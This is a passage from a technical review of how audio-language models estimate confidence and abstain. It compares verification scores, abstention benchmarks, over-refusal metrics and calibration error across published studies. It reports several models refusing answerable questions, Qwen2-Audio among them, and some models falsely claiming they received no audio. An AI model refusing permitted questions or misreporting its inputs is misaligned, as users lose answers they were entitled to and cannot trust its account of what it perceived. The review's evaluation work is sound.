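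Grace and Wang published their comparison in September 2026. They used the same benchmarks except Audio-Hallucination, and tested Audio Flamingo 3, Phi-4-Multimodal, Qwen2-Audio and the larger Qwen2.5-Omni. Because models can pick some positions more often than others, they moved the correct option through every position and averaged the results. On AQUA-Bench, Audio Flamingo 3 was right 54.5% of the time when the correct option was one of the first four, but only 19.7% when it was fifth, where the benchmark normally puts the option to abstain.

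The table gives AUROCs for the two models and five benchmarks that both studies cover.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, P(True) | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, P(aud) | Audio Flamingo 3, P(True) | Audio Flamingo 3, P(aud) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 0.82 | 0.588 | 0.72 | 0.623 |
| MMAR | 0.70 | 0.555 | 0.61 | 0.547 |
| MMSU | 0.78 | 0.525 | 0.69 | 0.537 |
| SAKURA | 0.76 | 0.737 | 0.69 | 0.555 |
| AQUA-Bench | 0.79 | 0.910 | 0.89 | 0.829 |

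On MMAU, an AUROC of 0.82 would make self-assessment a useful filter for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, while 0.588 is not much better than guessing. The gap is slightly wider on MMSU, almost disappears on SAKURA and reverses on AQUA-Bench.

P(True) was also unreliable in the first study. On Audio-Hallucination, a benchmark that tests for invented sounds, its AUROC was 0.71 for the larger Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.55 for the smaller one and 0.44 for Audio Flamingo 3. The 0.44 means that Audio Flamingo 3's wrong answers received higher P(True) scores than its right ones slightly more often than the reverse.

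Grace and Wang also removed the answer options and had the models reply in their own words. The mean AUROC of P(aud) on four benchmarks fell from 0.596 to 0.549. In another multiple-choice test, without the audio, the mean fell to 0.516. The signal in P(aud) is small on average, but it seems to depend on the recording.

### What could explain the gap

The P(True) and P(aud) questions are more similar than they sound. In their P(True) prompt, Kuan and colleagues ask the model whether audible evidence directly supports the answer, and tell it to ignore plausibility, common sense and outside knowledge. That is in substance a P(aud) question, so the distinction between truth and support probably doesn't explain much.

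Differences in the models, questions or marking probably don't explain the two studies' different verification results either. Both studies also measured how much ten sampled answers disagree, and for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B their AUROCs on this measure were within 0.04 of each other on all five benchmarks. Harder questions or different marking in one study should have changed these AUROCs too. The discrepancy seems to come from the verification step itself.

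The exact wording of the prompts is one possible explanation for the low result. Grace and Wang describe their prompts without printing them, though they have released their code. They tried several prompts and reported two, so the result does not depend on a single one. Still, work on text models suggests that small changes in wording can matter. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the confidence models state depends on how the request is phrased. Smaller models were less stable than larger ones, and the audio models here are small.

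The scoring may also differ. Kuan and colleagues divide the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". Grace and Wang define their score as the probability of the affirmative reply, and their formula includes no such division. Suppose a model gives "true" 0.60 and "false" 0.05 for the first answer, and "true" 0.70 and "false" 0.30 for the second. The undivided score ranks the second answer higher, 0.70 to 0.60, while the divided score ranks the first higher, 0.92 to 0.70. The difference matters only if the model often gives substantial probability to words other than the two options.

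What the model is shown when it verifies an answer may also matter. Grace and Wang had models begin their answers with the letter of an option. If the verification prompt showed little more than "B", that would be harder to check against the audio than "a dog barking". This is a guess, but reading the code should settle it.

None of this explains why P(aud) works so well for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on AQUA-Bench. A prompt about whether the audio supports the answer suits a benchmark about missing evidence, but P(aud) scored 0.575 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.270 for Phi-4-Multimodal. Phi-4-Multimodal's result may be inverted because the right choice for an unanswerable question is an option to abstain, and no sound in the recording "supports" abstaining. A model that answers the prompt literally would give low scores to its correct abstentions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B evidently does not, and neither study examines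 why.

To settle the disagreement directly, someone could run both prompts on the same set of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's MMAU answers and apply both scoring methods to each. Until then, neither 0.82 nor 0.588 is a safe figure to plan with, so a team that wants to use such a score should measure it with its own prompt and recordings.

### Asking before the answer

The results for P(IK) also look contradictory at first. Kuan and colleagues compared it with the model's actual chance of success, which they estimated by sampling 100 answers to each question and counting the correct ones. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMAU, the stated and actual chances differed by only 0.054 on average across groups of questions with similar confidence. Yet in Grace and Wang's comparison, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.582 for the same model and benchmark, and it ranged from 0.458 to 0.687 across all five benchmarks.

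Both figures can be correct, because the first measures calibration and the second measures ranking. The procedures may also differ. Grace and Wang's formula for self-verification includes the model's answer, whereas Kuan and colleagues ask for P(IK) before the model answers.

Kuan and colleagues found larger calibration errors when a question depended on hearing something subtle. On MMSU, the error for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was 0.212 on perception questions and 0.041 on reasoning questions, and they conclude that the model overestimates how well it hears. Its largest error on SAKURA, 0.227, was on recognising emotion in a voice. This fits what Javadi and colleagues saw in Qwen2-Audio. However, the 3-billion-parameter version showed the opposite pattern on MMSU, with errors of 0.093 for perception and 0.170 for reasoning, so these models may not all overestimate how well they hear.

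### What models write about noise without being asked

A model might also write in its reasoning that it cannot hear the audio. To study faithfulness, Mousavi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni and the reasoning version of Audio Flamingo 3 to think step by step before answering. They added white noise at five levels from −20 to 20 dB, and separately replaced the recording with silence. At −20 dB, the noise has ten times the amplitude of the original sound, so hardly anything else is audible.

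Another language model then compared each piece of reasoning with what the same audio model had written about the clean recording, and scored their similarity from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (same meaning). A high score is a bad sign when the recording has become inaudible, because the audio model is still describing sounds that can't be heard.

| Test set | Audio Flamingo 3, −20 dB | Qwen2.5-Omni, −20 dB | Audio Flamingo 3, silence | Qwen2.5-Omni, silence |
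|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAKURA, animals | 2.89 | 2.45 | 3.01 | 2.35 |
| SAKURA, gender | 3.17 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.95 |
| MMAR | 3.09 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 2.81 |
| MMAU | 3.57 | 3.22 | 3.65 | 3.39 |

Qwen2.5-Omni frequently wrote that it could not hear a signal, while Audio Flamingo 3 often described sounds that were not there. The models do differ, but less than this contrast suggests. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 3.39 on MMAU with complete silence, which is hard to reconcile with a model that usually reports hearing nothing. Part of the similarity may come from the question and its options, since a question about a violin can lead to reasoning about violins with or without a recording.

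The score is also an indirect measure, because a model that invents a different scene each time would get a low score even if it never reported that the audio was inaudible. Counting those reports would be more informative, and a tester could do it by hand on a few hundred examples.

Zhao and colleagues asked eleven models what the speaker says in recordings that do not contain enough evidence for an answer. Ten of them, including GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were right less than 10% of the time, and Qwen2-Audio was never right.

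A model's admission that it can't answer can also rest on a false claim. *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which Kimi-Audio, an open 7-billion-parameter model, declined to identify a sound, saying it had received no audio, even though the recording was included.

### Confidence in numbers and in words

People often ask text models for the probability that they are right, as a percentage, instead of a yes or no. No one seems to have tested audio-language models this way, so the evidence so far comes from text models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) asked 15 leading text models how confident they were in their answers. It graded the replies with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A wrong answer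 given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models did worse than a baseline of calibrated guessing.

Small models may do much worse. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities for the same answers. Some replies contained no number that a program could extract. Most of the audio models in this field are built on language models of similar size, so they probably would not do much better when asked for a percentage about a noisy recording.

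For newer commercial models, the closest evidence is how confident their responses sound. Abdoli and colleagues gave four Gemini models 2,242 short clips of everyday sounds, such as sirens, doorbells and running water. Each model reasoned freely and then had to choose one of 23 labels. A second language model judged how confident each response was, based on its wording. The share of wrong answers judged highly confident was 92.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 97.8% for 2.5 Pro, 99.9% for 3.1 Pro and 100% for 3.5 Flash.

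This test is somewhat unfair to the models because the prompt required a single choice and never asked about confidence. Many of the "wrong" answers were also partly right. Averaged over the classes, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the broad category of 87% of clips and the exact type of 61%. If a response confidently identifies a siren but then has to choose between police and ambulance, it counts as confidently wrong when it chooses the wrong one. Still, a listener who double-checks only when a response says "possibly" or "I'm not sure" would catch almost none of these mistakes.

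Accuracy did vary with the style of the reasoning. When Gemini 3.1 Pro simply wrote that a clip sounded like something, it was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% when it analysed pitch and timbre in detail. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 67.7% and 39.7%. But within three classes of sound where Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the simpler style, the difference nearly disappeared. Long analysis seems to be more common for kinds of sound that are hard to tell apart, so it is of little use for finding individual wrong answers.

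## Testing whether the model declines to answer or asks for a repeat

Users of a voice assistant rarely ask it to assess its own answers, so to protect them from bad ones it has to say "I don't know" or "Could you repeat that?" unprompted. To test whether a model does this, researchers ask questions that can't be answered from the audio and count how often it answers anyway. They also need to include answerable questions, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

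### Scoring refusals on answerable questions too

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in text models, sort responses into five groups. On an answerable question, a model can be right, be wrong or abstain. On an unanswerable one, it can only answer wrongly or abstain. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions of each kind and gets these results:

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
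|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Unanswerable | none possible | 40 | 60 |

The over-refusal rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%. Coverage, the share of all questions that the model answers, is 130 out of 200, or 65%. Abstention recall is the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstained. Wen and colleagues count the 20 wrong answers to answerable questions among those cases, because declining would have been better than answering wrongly. This gives a recall of 60 out of 120, or 50%. Audio studies usually leave such answers out, which would give 60 out of 100, or 60%. Either definition is reasonable, but recall figures are comparable only between studies that use the same one.

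A model that abstained on all 200 questions would have a recall of 100% by both definitions, but also an over-refusal rate of 100% and coverage of zero. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy, abstention and coverage together. Encouraging a model to abstain often increases both correct refusals and over-refusals. Similarly, some wordings made audio models confirm more sounds, whether or not the sounds were present.

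### Masking the words that carry the answer

In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made answerable and unanswerable versions of the same recording that differ in little else. In one recording, a speaker says that pasta is their favourite food and asks what the other person's is. The other person says, "I like steak the most." A program finds the word "steak" in the audio and replaces it with white noise, so listeners can no longer tell what the second speaker's favourite food is.

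A burst of noise might change a model's behaviour no matter which word it covers, so as a control, the program masks a randomly chosen function word, such as "the" or "you", in another copy of the recording. The question can still be answered from this copy. The model receives each version with a typed question and a short instruction to answer it based on the audio. The instruction doesn't mention refusing or asking for a repeat.

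GPT-4o then grades the replies. Competence, C, is the percentage of correct answers on the original recordings and the control copies. Repair, R, is the average score on the copies without the answer. A reply gets 1 point if it attributes the problem to missing audio or asks for the missing words, half a point if it is a bare "I don't know", and nothing if it gives a specific answer, even a lucky one. The benchmark's Evaluability Awareness and Repair (EAR) score is the harmonic mean of the two:

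EAR = 2 · C · R / (C + R)

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average is. On WDYL, a set of short conversations, Gemini 2.5 had a C of 99.5 and an R of 63.0, so its EAR was 2 × 99.5 × 63.0 / 162.5, or 77.2. On SLUE-SQA-5, which has longer and acoustically harder recordings, its C was 65.7 and its R was 11.2, so its EAR was 2 × 65.7 × 11.2 / 76.9, or 19.1. An ordinary average would have been 38.5, even though the model got no credit on more than three-quarters of the recordings with the answer removed.

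| Model | WDYL: C | WDYL: R | WDYL: EAR | SLUE-SQA-5: C | SLUE-SQA-5: R | SLUE-SQA-5: EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 | 77.2 | 65.7 | 11.2 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 | 39.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8 | 14.2 | 23.7 | 39.5 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 40.6 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 53.5 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
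| Qwen2-Audio | 5.5 | 37.7 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 10.1 | 15.0 |

Ranked by repair alone, Qwen2-Audio would come second on WDYL, ahead of GPT-4o. But it answered only 5.5% of the answerable questions correctly, so it was probably giving unhelpful replies whatever the recording contained. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 77.3% of those questions correctly but almost never initiated repair when the answer was missing from the recording. EAR rightly ranks both models low, but it doesn't show how often either model refused answerable questions, because C counts refusals and wrong answers alike. A tester would also want that refusal rate.

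The same model may decline to guess one masked word but guess another. When the word "steak" was masked in one recording, Audio Flamingo 3, DeSTA2.5-Audio, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 all declined to name a food. In another recording, one speaker likes Miami and the other speaker's favourite city, Boston, is masked. When asked for the second speaker's favourite city, the four models answered Miami, Michigan, Paris and London.

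Huang and colleagues conclude that longer recordings make it harder to notice that the answer is missing, but their results support this only in part. Repair was lower on SLUE-SQA-5 than on WDYL for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2-Audio, but higher for the other four models in the table. Gemini may also be able to answer some questions about public facts without hearing the answer, and the grading rules give no credit for that.

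Most models' EAR scores also rose when the researchers masked a longer stretch around the answer, presumably because the missing audio was easier to notice. Another possible explanation is that a tight mask leaves traces of the word at its edges. Human listeners confirmed that the masked recordings were unanswerable, which makes this less likely. However, a model might still use traces too faint for a person to identify. Replacing the white noise with silence, music or other voices changed the scores but largely preserved the models' ranking. Telling the models to transcribe the recording before answering helped some a little and others not at all.

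Despite the benchmark's name, a model can get a high repair score without often asking for a repeat. Audio Flamingo 3's reply to the steak question was that the food "is not mentioned in the audio", which Huang and colleagues present as good behaviour. The reply avoids naming the wrong food, but it is false, because the speaker did mention the food and noise covered it. In a live conversation, this reply wouldn't tell the user that repeating one word would be enough. The benchmark gives models little reason to ask, because the recordings are of other people, who can't repeat themselves. Tests of voice products should count requests to repeat separately from other refusals.

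### Synthetic speech and a conclusion that did not last

Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, left the recordings intact and asked questions that the recordings had never answered, rather than masking an answer that was there. They compared Qwen2-Audio with a cascade in which Whisper-medium transcribes the recording and the text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers from the transcript. They reasoned that if the cascade declined correctly, the recording must contain the information needed to decline, so Qwen2-Audio's failures would come from poor reasoning rather than poor audio perception.

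They began with 40 passages read by a speech synthesiser, taken from a spoken version of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Of their 100 questions, 30 had an answer stated in the passage, 30 had one that a listener could infer, and 40 had none. A language model wrote most of the questions, and two annotators who had not written them checked them. The unanswerable questions asked about things the passage never mentioned, unmentioned details of things it did mention, or unrelated topics, or they rested on false assumptions.

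Each system answered under two prompts. The plain prompt told it only to listen and answer. The other told it to use only information from the audio and to reply "The audio does not provide that information" if the answer was missing.

| System and prompt | Synthetic speech: answers invented | Synthetic speech: over-refusal | Human speech: answers invented | Human speech: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
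| Qwen2-Audio, plain | 92.5% | 6.7% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, told it may decline | 17.5% | 61.7% | 69.8% | 0.7% |
| Cascade, plain | 62.5% | 0.0% | 87.2% | 0.7% |
| Cascade, told it may decline | 2.5% | 6.7% | 67.7% | 11.3% |

On synthetic speech with the plain prompt, Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 37 of the 40 unanswerable questions. For example, it named Johann Gutenberg as the printer of Luther's writings of 1521. When the prompt allowed it to decline, it invented answers to only 7 of the 40, but it also refused 37 of the 60 answerable questions. With the same instruction, the cascade invented one answer and refused four answerable questions, which suggests that Qwen2-Audio's failure was one of reasoning.

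The researchers then repeated the test on human speech, using recordings of 40 people reading SQuAD paragraphs aloud. They asked 141 answerable questions and 235 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions came from SQuAD 2.0, where crowdworkers had deliberately written them to look answerable. The cascade no longer had an advantage on this test. When allowed to decline, it invented answers to 67.7% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen2-Audio to 69.8%, a difference well within sampling error. The cascade also refused more of the answerable questions and got fewer of them right (68.8% against 79.4%).

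### Separating the voice from the questions

Both the speech and the questions had changed, so either could have caused the difference. Nesterenko and colleagues had both a synthetic and a human recording of 26 of the paragraphs, along with 214 questions about them, 126 of them unanswerable. They trimmed each recording to 30 seconds, the most Qwen2-Audio can process, and asked both systems the same questions about both versions.

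Because the questions are paired, McNemar's test can be used, which is more sensitive than comparing two percentages. It uses only the questions on which a system's behaviour changed between the two recordings. If the voice made no difference, the changes should go in each direction about equally often. With permission to decline, the cascade invented an answer for the human recording but not the synthetic one on 72 questions, and did the reverse on 3. If the voice made no difference, the probability of a split this uneven would be below one in a trillion. For Qwen2-Audio, the difference between the two recordings could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

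The table shows the share of unanswerable questions for which each system made up an answer when allowed to decline. From left to right, the columns differ first in the questions and then in the voice.

| System | Model-written questions, synthetic voice | SQuAD 2.0 questions, synthetic voice | SQuAD 2.0 questions, human voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.5% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| Cascade | 2.5% | 11.1% | 65.9% |

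Harder questions seem to explain Qwen2-Audio's drop, while the human voice seems to explain most of the cascade's drop. The voice comparison is well controlled, but the question comparison is less so because the passages and their lengths also changed.

The change in the cascade must have come from the transcripts. Whisper-medium made errors on the human recordings, such as "Ontario" for "Monterey", but it is unclear why these errors would lead the text model to invent so many more answers. Between the two voices, the cascade's accuracy on answerable questions fell by 15 points, while its invented answers rose by 55. Perhaps a garbled passage makes it harder to tell that a fact is missing. Giving the text model the original written paragraph instead of Whisper's transcript would show how much of the rise comes from transcription errors.

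Qwen2-Audio's over-refusal rate of 61.7% is also hard to interpret. With a synthetic voice and permission to decline, the model got 87.5% of the answerable paired questions right, so it refused at most 12.5% of them. Synthetic speech therefore doesn't explain the high figure. Nesterenko and colleagues think the length of the original recordings lowered the model's accuracy, since they all ran 31 to 55 seconds, which is over its limit. But only one of the 24 stated answers they could locate in the transcripts came after the cutoff. Half of the answerable questions in that set required an inference, which probably contributed. The 61.7% shows that permission to decline can do serious harm, but it isn't a typical rate.

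The first grading program also nearly misled the researchers. It compared answers on the human recordings with the reference word for word, so it marked "thirty-two degrees Celsius" wrong when the reference was "32 °C". Using a language model to compare meaning instead raised measured accuracy by up to 30 points, with the largest gains for the cascade.

All the human recordings were of people reading English text aloud, and both systems came from the Qwen family, so the exact figures may not carry over to spontaneous speech or other models. Even so, a team that generates its test questions with a speech synthesiser could overestimate how well its system declines to answer, especially if that system is a cascade. Sampling several answers and measuring their semantic entropy detected invented answers no better than chance on these data, but a probe of the model's internal vectors did better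 than chance.

### Three ways to make a multiple-choice question unanswerable

Free-form answers are harder to grade, which is one reason many benchmarks offer options. Kuan and Lee (2026), in *AQUA-Bench*, altered ordinary multiple-choice questions in one of three ways:

- They removed the correct option. For a barking dog, the choices might be cat, bird, lion, frog and "none of the above".
- They replaced the options with ones of the wrong kind, such as happy, sad, surprised and angry for a question about which instrument is playing.
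- They replaced the question with one that the sound can't settle, such as the colour of the barking dog.

The test uses recordings of animals, musical instruments and human sounds such as coughs and laughter, along with questions adapted from the general benchmark MMAU. For the altered questions, Kuan and Lee report conditional accuracy, which counts a question only if the model answered the original version correctly. This separates a failure to abstain from a failure to recognise the sound, but it can leave very few cases. The older open model LTU got only 5.0% of the original animal questions right, so its conditional accuracy of 61.1% on those with the correct option missing is based on a handful of recordings.

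The table gives results for the animal sounds, with no special instruction about abstaining.

| Model | Original question | Correct option missing | Options of the wrong kind | Question the sound can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 91.9% | 23.6% | 78.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.4% | 20.5% | 83.6% | 86.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 55.3% | 82.0% | 64.6% |
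| GPT-4o-Audio | 86.1% | 51.0% | 86.1% | 80.0% |

Most of these models did worst when the correct option was missing. This is also the only version that requires using the recording, since a model has to compare an option such as "cat" with the audio to reject it. A model could reject the other examples from the text alone, because "happy" is a bad answer to any question about instruments and no recording reveals a dog's colour.

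Adding an instruction to choose "none of the above" when no option fits improved every model's results. Asking for step-by-step reasoning about whether the question was answerable raised Qwen2.5-Omni from 20.5% to 59.1% on the missing-option questions and Audio Flamingo 3 from 0.7% to 31.9%. These gains are hard to judge without knowing how often the models wrongly decline answerable questions. Kuan and Lee describe adding "none of the above" only to the altered questions, where it is always correct, so a model that chose it whenever it appeared would score 100%. A fairer test would also offer that option on the answerable questions.

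### When the option to abstain is always last

AQUA-Bench also makes abstaining option E, the position where Audio Flamingo 3 was right only 19.7% of the time, compared with 54.5% at A to D. A model that never chose E would score zero on the unanswerable questions even if it recognised that they had no answer, while a model that favoured E would appear more cautious than it was.

Grace and Wang suggest that position bias may explain some of the low scores that others have reported for Audio Flamingo 3. It can't explain all the results in the table, though. The correct choice was in the same position in all the altered questions, yet Qwen2.5-Omni scored 20.5% on one version and more than 80% on the other two.

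Rotating the options, as Grace and Wang did, removes most of the distortion but takes up to five times as many queries. A tester could instead put the option to abstain in a random position for each question, which takes no extra queries. The tester could then report accuracy by position to show whether a bias remains.

Removing the options avoids the problem, but the available comparison doesn't clearly show whether this helps models abstain. Without options, the average accuracy of four models rose from 49.9% to 59.4% on AQUA-Bench but fell sharply on the other benchmarks. Grace and Wang think models can abstain more easily in their own words. However, the 49.9% covers the whole benchmark, while the 59.4% covers only the original questions and those that don't match the audio. The prompt for the mismatched questions also included a hint about abstaining. Leaving out the questions with a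 missing correct option, on which most models do badly, could have produced much of the rise.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with the recording

A reply can count as a correct refusal even if the model hasn't noticed anything wrong with the audio. *HalluAudio* has 5,720 questions about speech, music and other sounds, of which 621 are deliberately invalid. In 192 of these, Zhao and colleagues ask what the speaker says in a recording without intelligible speech. Of the eleven models tested, only Llama-Omni2 did well on this task, scoring 99.93%. But in the one example they print, it replies that it has no access to the recording. Their scoring program puts such replies in the same category as "I cannot determine", so the model may have scored well by giving a stock reply, not by noticing that the recording had no intelligible speech.

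Qwen2-Audio refused the wrong questions. In the same printed example, it did not refuse and reported the words "Kids are talking by the door." Yet it often refused questions that had an answer. When asked which of two instances of a word the speaker said faster, it was right only 3.35% of the time, while guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Zhao and colleagues measured a very high refusal rate on these questions.

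Gemini 2.5 Flash refused even more widely and averaged 16.6% on the speech tasks, the lowest of the eleven models. One of its replies was that it had no access to external audio files. It recognised 83.6% of the animal sounds in AQUA-Bench, so the audio may not have reached it properly in some of these tests. If so, the set-up caused the low score. Before scoring refusals, a tester should check that the model can answer an easy question about each file.

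*HalluAudio*'s automatic scoring also overstates how often models invent claims. For *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) had people examine 1,000 responses to *HalluAudio*'s questions. These annotators found far fewer invented claims than the automatic scoring did, because the scoring counted some admissions of uncertainty and corrections of false assumptions as errors.

Soi and colleagues built a benchmark of 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,000 clips. Half of the questions contain a false claim about the audio, for example by asking how many times a cat meows in a clip that contains only a doorbell. The other half concern facts beyond the recording, such as who recorded the sound of breaking glass and with which microphone. A language model judges whether each response asserts something that neither the audio nor an outside source supports. Its judgments matched human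 labels in 90.1% of a sample, but the researchers also used that sample to refine the model's instructions, so agreement on new responses may be somewhat lower.

| Model | Music | Other sounds | Speech | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 54.4% | 40.4% | 14.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.6% | 33.0% | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 68.8% | 61.8% | 30.4% | 53.6% |

The figures are the share of responses with unsupported claims, so lower is better. Qwen2.5-Omni's overall rate is low partly because it abstained on about three-quarters of the factual questions about speech and other sounds. Like AQUA-Bench, this benchmark doesn't penalize over-refusal, so a model that always replied "I can't tell" would have a rate of zero.

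Qwen2.5-Omni invented an answer to only 1.4% of questions about who made a recording or with what equipment, and it usually recognised that a sound can't reveal a dog's colour. But it chose "none of the above" for only 20.5% of animal sounds when the correct option was missing, and it almost never noticed masked words in the *Pardon?* test. The model seems to have learned which kinds of questions audio can't answer. It is much worse at noticing when a particular recording lacks an answer that such recordings normally contain, which a voice system needs to do in a noisy room.

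### What is known about current commercial models

Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released in August 2026, is the newest commercial model in these studies. It made unsupported claims in 36.5% of responses overall, but most of these errors concerned music and other sounds, so this figure overstates the problem for a voice assistant. On questions about speech, the rate was 14.7%, and it was 9.5% when the question contained a false claim about the recording. These are the lowest rates for speech among the ten models that Soi and colleagues tested. However, the speech clips came from collections of people reading aloud, with no added noise. The results therefore measure how well the model resists misleading questions, but they don't test whether it detects that it has misheard a question.

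The evidence on missing words comes from older models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 both got more than 90% of the answerable WDYL questions right but still answered many questions whose answers were masked. Their successors may do better, but none of the studies discussed here tested GPT-Live-1.1 or Gemini 3.8 Live.

A customer could adapt the masking test to these models. For a voice assistant, the masked word should be part of the user's own request, such as the city in "Book me a table in Boston tonight". The tester would play the intact request, a copy with "me" masked and a copy with "Boston" masked, all in human voices. A good assistant would carry out the first two requests and ask which city the user meant in the third. The sample needs to be fairly large. With 40 unanswerable questions, Nesterenko and colleagues could only estimate that Qwen2-Audio invented answers between 80% and 97% of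 the time. A later test with 235 questions gave a narrower range of 64% to 75%.

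## Measuring confidence from answer probabilities and repeated samples

A voice system can compute an uncertainty score for each answer, from token probabilities or repeated samples, and withhold the most uncertain answers instead of relying on the model to decline. On multiple-choice questions about audio, if you pair a right answer with a wrong one, the better scoring methods give the wrong answer the higher uncertainty roughly three-quarters of the time. They are much less useful when a model gives the same made-up answer every time.

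### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on calibration. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) · |accᵢ − confᵢ|

Here, bin i holds nᵢ of the N answers. The table gives an invented example with 100 answers.

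| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The weighted gaps add up to 0.23, so the ECE is 23%. This model is not underconfident in any bin, so its ECE equals its average confidence (74%) minus its accuracy (51%). If a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, its ECE is larger than that difference, because the absolute values stop the gaps from cancelling.

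The choice of bins affects the result. If the bins have equal width, some may contain very few answers, which makes the share of right answers in them unreliable. In *Walking Through Uncertainty*, Kuan and colleagues avoid this by putting about the same number of answers in every bin.

### Calibration on questions about time

Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy measured ECE on two audio-language models in *Benchmarking and Confidence Evaluation of LALMs For Temporal Reasoning* (Interspeech 2025). They joined short recordings of everyday sounds into longer clips and wrote multiple-choice questions about which sound lasted longest, which sound came after another, or how many different sources the clip contained. Six people who tried 45 of the questions got 81% to 99% right, depending on the task.

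To measure confidence, the researchers took 15 questions per task and made 60 altered versions of each by combining 4 changes to the text with 15 changes to the audio. They reworded questions, inserted silence between sounds and changed the loudness. They also changed the order or length of the sounds when this didn't change the right answer. The table gives results for Qwen2-Audio and for SALMONN, an older open model with 13 billion parameters.

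| Task | Qwen2-Audio: accuracy | Qwen2-Audio: ECE | Qwen2-Audio: answers changed | SALMONN: accuracy | SALMONN: ECE | SALMONN: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 48.7% | 27.5% | 31.1% | 46.2% | 13.9% | 24.3% |
| Order | 49.3% | 27.1% | 23.0% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 33.2% |
| Counting | 16.6% | 60.3% | 24.4% | 17.3% | 42.2% | 7.0% |
| All three | 38.2% | 38.3% | 26.2% | 34.9% | 18.2% | 21.5% |

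The two models were about equally accurate overall, but Qwen2-Audio's expected calibration error (ECE) was twice as large. Its accuracy and ECE add up to between 76% and 77% on every task. If it was overconfident in every confidence bin, that sum is its average confidence, which would then have been nearly the same for counting, where it got 17% right, as for putting sounds in order, where it got 49% right.

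That would make its confidence hard to correct. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists temperature scaling among the methods for correcting a trained model's confidence. This method divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. But a single constant can't lower confidence by 27 points on two tasks and by 60 on the third if the model is equally confident on all three.

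SALMONN's overall ECE of 18.2% slightly understates its calibration error. Its average ECE across the three tasks is 22.9%, and the overall figure is probably lower because overconfidence on one task cancels underconfidence on another when their answers fall in the same bin. Both models' results also come from only 45 original questions, so the 2,700 altered versions make the sample look larger than it is.

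### How often harmless changes alter the answer

The "answers changed" columns give the study's second measure, the share of altered versions on which the model's answer differs from its answer to the original. None of the alterations changes the right answer, so a model that understood the clip would never change its answer. A tester can compute this share without the right answers or the model's probabilities, so the measure also works on commercial models.

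A system that rarely changes its answers is not necessarily accurate. On the counting task, SALMONN changed only 7.0% of its answers but got just 17.3% right, below the 26.5% from random guessing. It seems to have defaulted to one answer regardless of what the clip contained. The most accurate system in the study, in which a large text model answered from SALMONN's written description of the clip, was also the least stable. It got 55.9% right but changed 40.6% of its answers.

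A model can change its answer because the wording or order of the options changed, even when the recording is the same. In *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025) kept the recordings the same and tested all 24 orders of the four options. On MMAU, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averaged 68.1% accuracy but answered only 49% of the questions correctly in every order. When the wrong options were reworded without changing their meaning, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy ranged from 46.4% to 73.3%. López and colleagues suspect that models favour longer options, since rewording usually added words. Changed answers are therefore better evidence of trouble processing the audio if testers alter the audio and the text separately. The temporal reasoning study reports only the combined effect.

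### Entropy of words and of meanings

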